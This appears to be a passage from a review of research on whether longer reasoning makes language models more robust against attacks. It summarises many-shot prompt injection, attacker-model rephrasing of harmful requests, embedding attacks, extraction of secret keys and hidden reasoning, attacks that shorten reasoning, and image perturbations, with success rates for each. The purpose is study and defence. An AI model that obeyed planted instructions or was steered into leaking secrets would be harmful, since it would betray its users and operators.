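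Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning improves adversarial robustness in two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. They requested different amounts of reasoning and measured the compute each model used. They did not train the models against the attacks or describe the attacks to them.

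In the main tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker wanted the answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Zaremba and colleagues varied the attacker's resources as well:

- A many-shot attack fills the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and its strength is the number of tokens.
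- An attacker model writes a new message after each failure, up to 25 times.
- A white-box attack optimises embeddings directly, with more vectors or more training steps.
- In a separate web-browsing task, the attacker plants more copies of an instruction on a page.

The success rate of many-shot attacks of every length tended to zero as reasoning increased. Attack success also reached zero in most settings of the browsing task. Stronger attacks still did better at any given amount of reasoning, so an attacker could respond by strengthening the attack. The embedding attack was the hardest to stop. More reasoning usually helped, but the attack still worked well with enough optimised vectors.

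In some tasks, the first small increases in reasoning helped the attacker. When the attack aims to make the model multiply its answer by seven, a model that hardly reasons may attempt the multiplication and fail.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest. The testers broke the model at every level, but they collected only 20 successful prompts at each, so the averages are rough.

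### Clear rules and ambiguous requests

Reasoning did not help when the attacker model could rephrase harmful requests freely. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long o1 reasoned.

A maths problem has one right answer, and the rule about the marked passage makes clear what to ignore. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to detect that an instruction comes from inside the passage. A harmful request may contain no equivalent fact to detect. In one example, the attacker model turned a request for ways to hide dangerous plans from a crisis helpline into a request for an educational comparison of privacy technologies. OpenAI's policy probably allows an answer to the second request, so a model that applies the policy perfectly will still answer it. The automatic grader compared that answer with the original request and counted it as a success for the attacker.

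Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between the grader and the policy, rather than a failure of robustness. This explanation seems right for the examples they print, but they don't report how many of the successful attacks it covers. The distinction also matters little to an attacker who obtained the information they wanted.

Known jailbreaks were less of a problem. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 published jailbreaks to 60 prohibited requests and scored only the worst tenth of the responses to each request. By this measure, o1 improved almost steadily as it reasoned longer. These attacks mostly disguise a request that remains clearly prohibited, so a model that reasons longer still has a violation to detect.

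### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the budget or adding the word "Wait" if the model was about to stop earlier.

The results largely agreed with OpenAI's. With the longest reasoning budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in its data, up from 35% with the shortest. It also protected a secret key in its prompt in about 80% of extraction attempts, up from 60%. In both tests, the prompt contained an explicit rule. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

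These figures count only the final answer. If an attacker can read the reasoning too, every extra token is another chance to reveal something. Suppose each token has at least a probability p of revealing it, whatever came before. Over L tokens, the probability of a leak is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With p = 0.0001, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found the same trend in practice when they scored the reasoning instead of the answer. As the reasoning budget grew, a 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

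That drop exaggerates the danger, because a model's reasoning can address a planted instruction that its final output doesn't follow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who plants instructions usually cares only about the final output. But a leaked key does harm whether it appears in the reasoning or the final output, and robustness to key extraction fell by about 60% in the same model.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Some models call tools while they reason, so a planted instruction can cause harm before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation of this, one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Participants in a public competition also extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini, at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

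An attacker may also be able to influence the reasoning itself. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) planted instructions written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time, while ordinary user requests with the same goals never did.

### Who controls the length of the reasoning

Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and become much more vulnerable, though the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. Defenders can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

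At all but the lowest requested level of reasoning, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case. Zaremba and colleagues suspect unproductive loops, which an attacker could learn to trigger. The more effective attacks may also simply have taken the model longer to think about.

Even without an attacker, a long input can shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that reasoning in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 with a long input. A prompt asking for maximum effort made reasoning about 14% longer both with and without the long input, so the long input still halved it. Agents often read long web pages and files, so a developer who selects high effort for them may not get it.

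### Reasoning effort and prompt injection in 2026

Newer models sometimes gain a lot from longer reasoning. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in an online shop designed to steer them away from the best purchase for the user. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then stopped improving.

More reasoning can also help a model recognise harmful intent scattered across a long text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. This qualifies the earlier finding that reasoning doesn't help with harmful requests. It can help when the hard part is recognising the request rather than deciding whether the policy allows it.

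The gains from longer reasoning are less reliable against attackers who adapt to the model. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker whose single attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort. In the 2025 competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally and o3-mini hardly at all. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable in nearly all scenarios.

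The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's safety tests. The table gives the share of injection attempts that succeeded with reasoning on and off, without additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding, on / off | Computer use, on / off | Browser, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
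| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |

Reasoning cut the attack success rate by more than half in two of the nine comparisons, nearly doubled it in another, and changed it little in the other six. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 lowered the rate by a factor of 4 to 43. In the coding test, part of that drop may be an artefact, because the attacker had practised on earlier models. The new model also differs in training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public competition, likewise found that model family and training recipe seemed to matter more than capability.

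Reasoning had equally inconsistent effects on earlier Claude models. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that reasoning lowered the success rate of single attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 31.6% to 18.3% in coding but raised it from 19.0% to 41.8% in computer use. On one outside benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts broke Opus 4.6 in 21.7% of cases with reasoning and 14.8% without. Anthropic did not see this increase in its other tests of Opus 4.6 and has no explanation for it.

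*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) partly explains how longer reasoning affects robustness. Without reasoning, whether an agent obeys a planted instruction depends largely on its situation when it reads the instruction. With reasoning, part of the decision comes later, and agents often discuss the instruction early but settle on a response only near the end. The extra text gives the model a chance to reject the instruction or to talk itself into following it.

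### What the model needs beforehand

Zaremba and colleagues say longer reasoning can help only if a model can tell data from instructions and knows a rule for what to do when they conflict. Reasoning then helps it apply the rule to an unfamiliar case. In the maths tasks, the rule was in the prompt, so the models needed no training against those particular attacks. For harmful requests, they had to rely on rules learned in safety training.

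With images, reasoning may not help unless the model can still interpret the attacked input. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of pictures altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot, and still misclassified 39% with the most reasoning tested. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning adds more robustness to models that already have some. It compares three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, on 200 pictures of the same kind, with 30 possible answers per question.

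| Adversarial training | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly, but the three models gained 13, 19 and 22 pictures out of 200, and differences that small between them could easily be chance. Their white-box test separates the models more clearly. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64/255, and the prompt could include a correct description of the picture with an instruction to trust it over the image. The description was repeated up to five times as a form of extra compute. Against the heavily adversarially trained model, the attack needed 25 steps without the description, 51 with one copy and 63 with five. Against the model without adversarial training, it needed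 6, 7 and 7.

The heavily trained model therefore gained mostly from having the rule and the description, and less from the repetition. Repeating a correct answer is also a poor substitute for reasoning, so a better test used a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning per image improved its robustness significantly only after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images.

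This evidence counts against claim (b), that a large model is robust with no further measures, even if "large" includes the compute used to answer. The image results are closer to claim (c), since adversarial training made the extra compute useful. For text with a clear rule in the prompt, longer reasoning is a general measure that requires no knowledge of the attack. Adding parameters alone has rarely matched this, but longer reasoning still depends on the model having been trained to follow such rules.

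### The same compute spent three ways

Extending QwQ-32B's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens raised the share of planted instructions it ignored from 35% to 75%. The model has 32 billion parameters, and generating a token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, so the longer reasoning takes about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 160 times as much as the shorter.

The same compute per answer could run a model with about 5 trillion parameters for 100 tokens, not counting the much larger amount of compute needed to train it. Nobody has published the robustness of such a model under this test. The closest comparison is in *CAVEAT*, where the three sizes of GPT-5.6, from smallest to largest, made the best purchase 0.0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time at low effort. Going from the middle size to the largest gained 40 points, and raising the largest model's effort gained another 38. OpenAI has not published the models'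 sizes, so we can't convert these gains into FLOPs. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored zero. In McDonald and colleagues' tests, open models with 72 and 90 billion parameters classified 13.0% and 27.0% of the attacked pictures correctly, though they had to choose among a thousand answers instead of 30.

A developer pays for adversarial training once, but for longer reasoning on every prompt. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with *MixAT* cost about $53 in computing time. If a processor rents for $2 an hour and performs 4×10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, $53 buys about 4×10¹⁹ FLOPs, enough for 16,000 tokens of reasoning on each of roughly 40,000 prompts. Any widely used service would pass that number quickly. The training reduced the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 7.5%, although the model then also refused many harmless requests. The two methods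 aren't interchangeable, because longer reasoning made almost no difference to harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' tests, and those tests didn't measure *MixAT*'s effect on planted instructions.

Developers can use longer reasoning selectively, which is an advantage. An agent might reason at length only before it sends money or deletes files. If that happens on one prompt in a hundred, the reasoning will use as much compute as the adversarial training only after about 4 million prompts.
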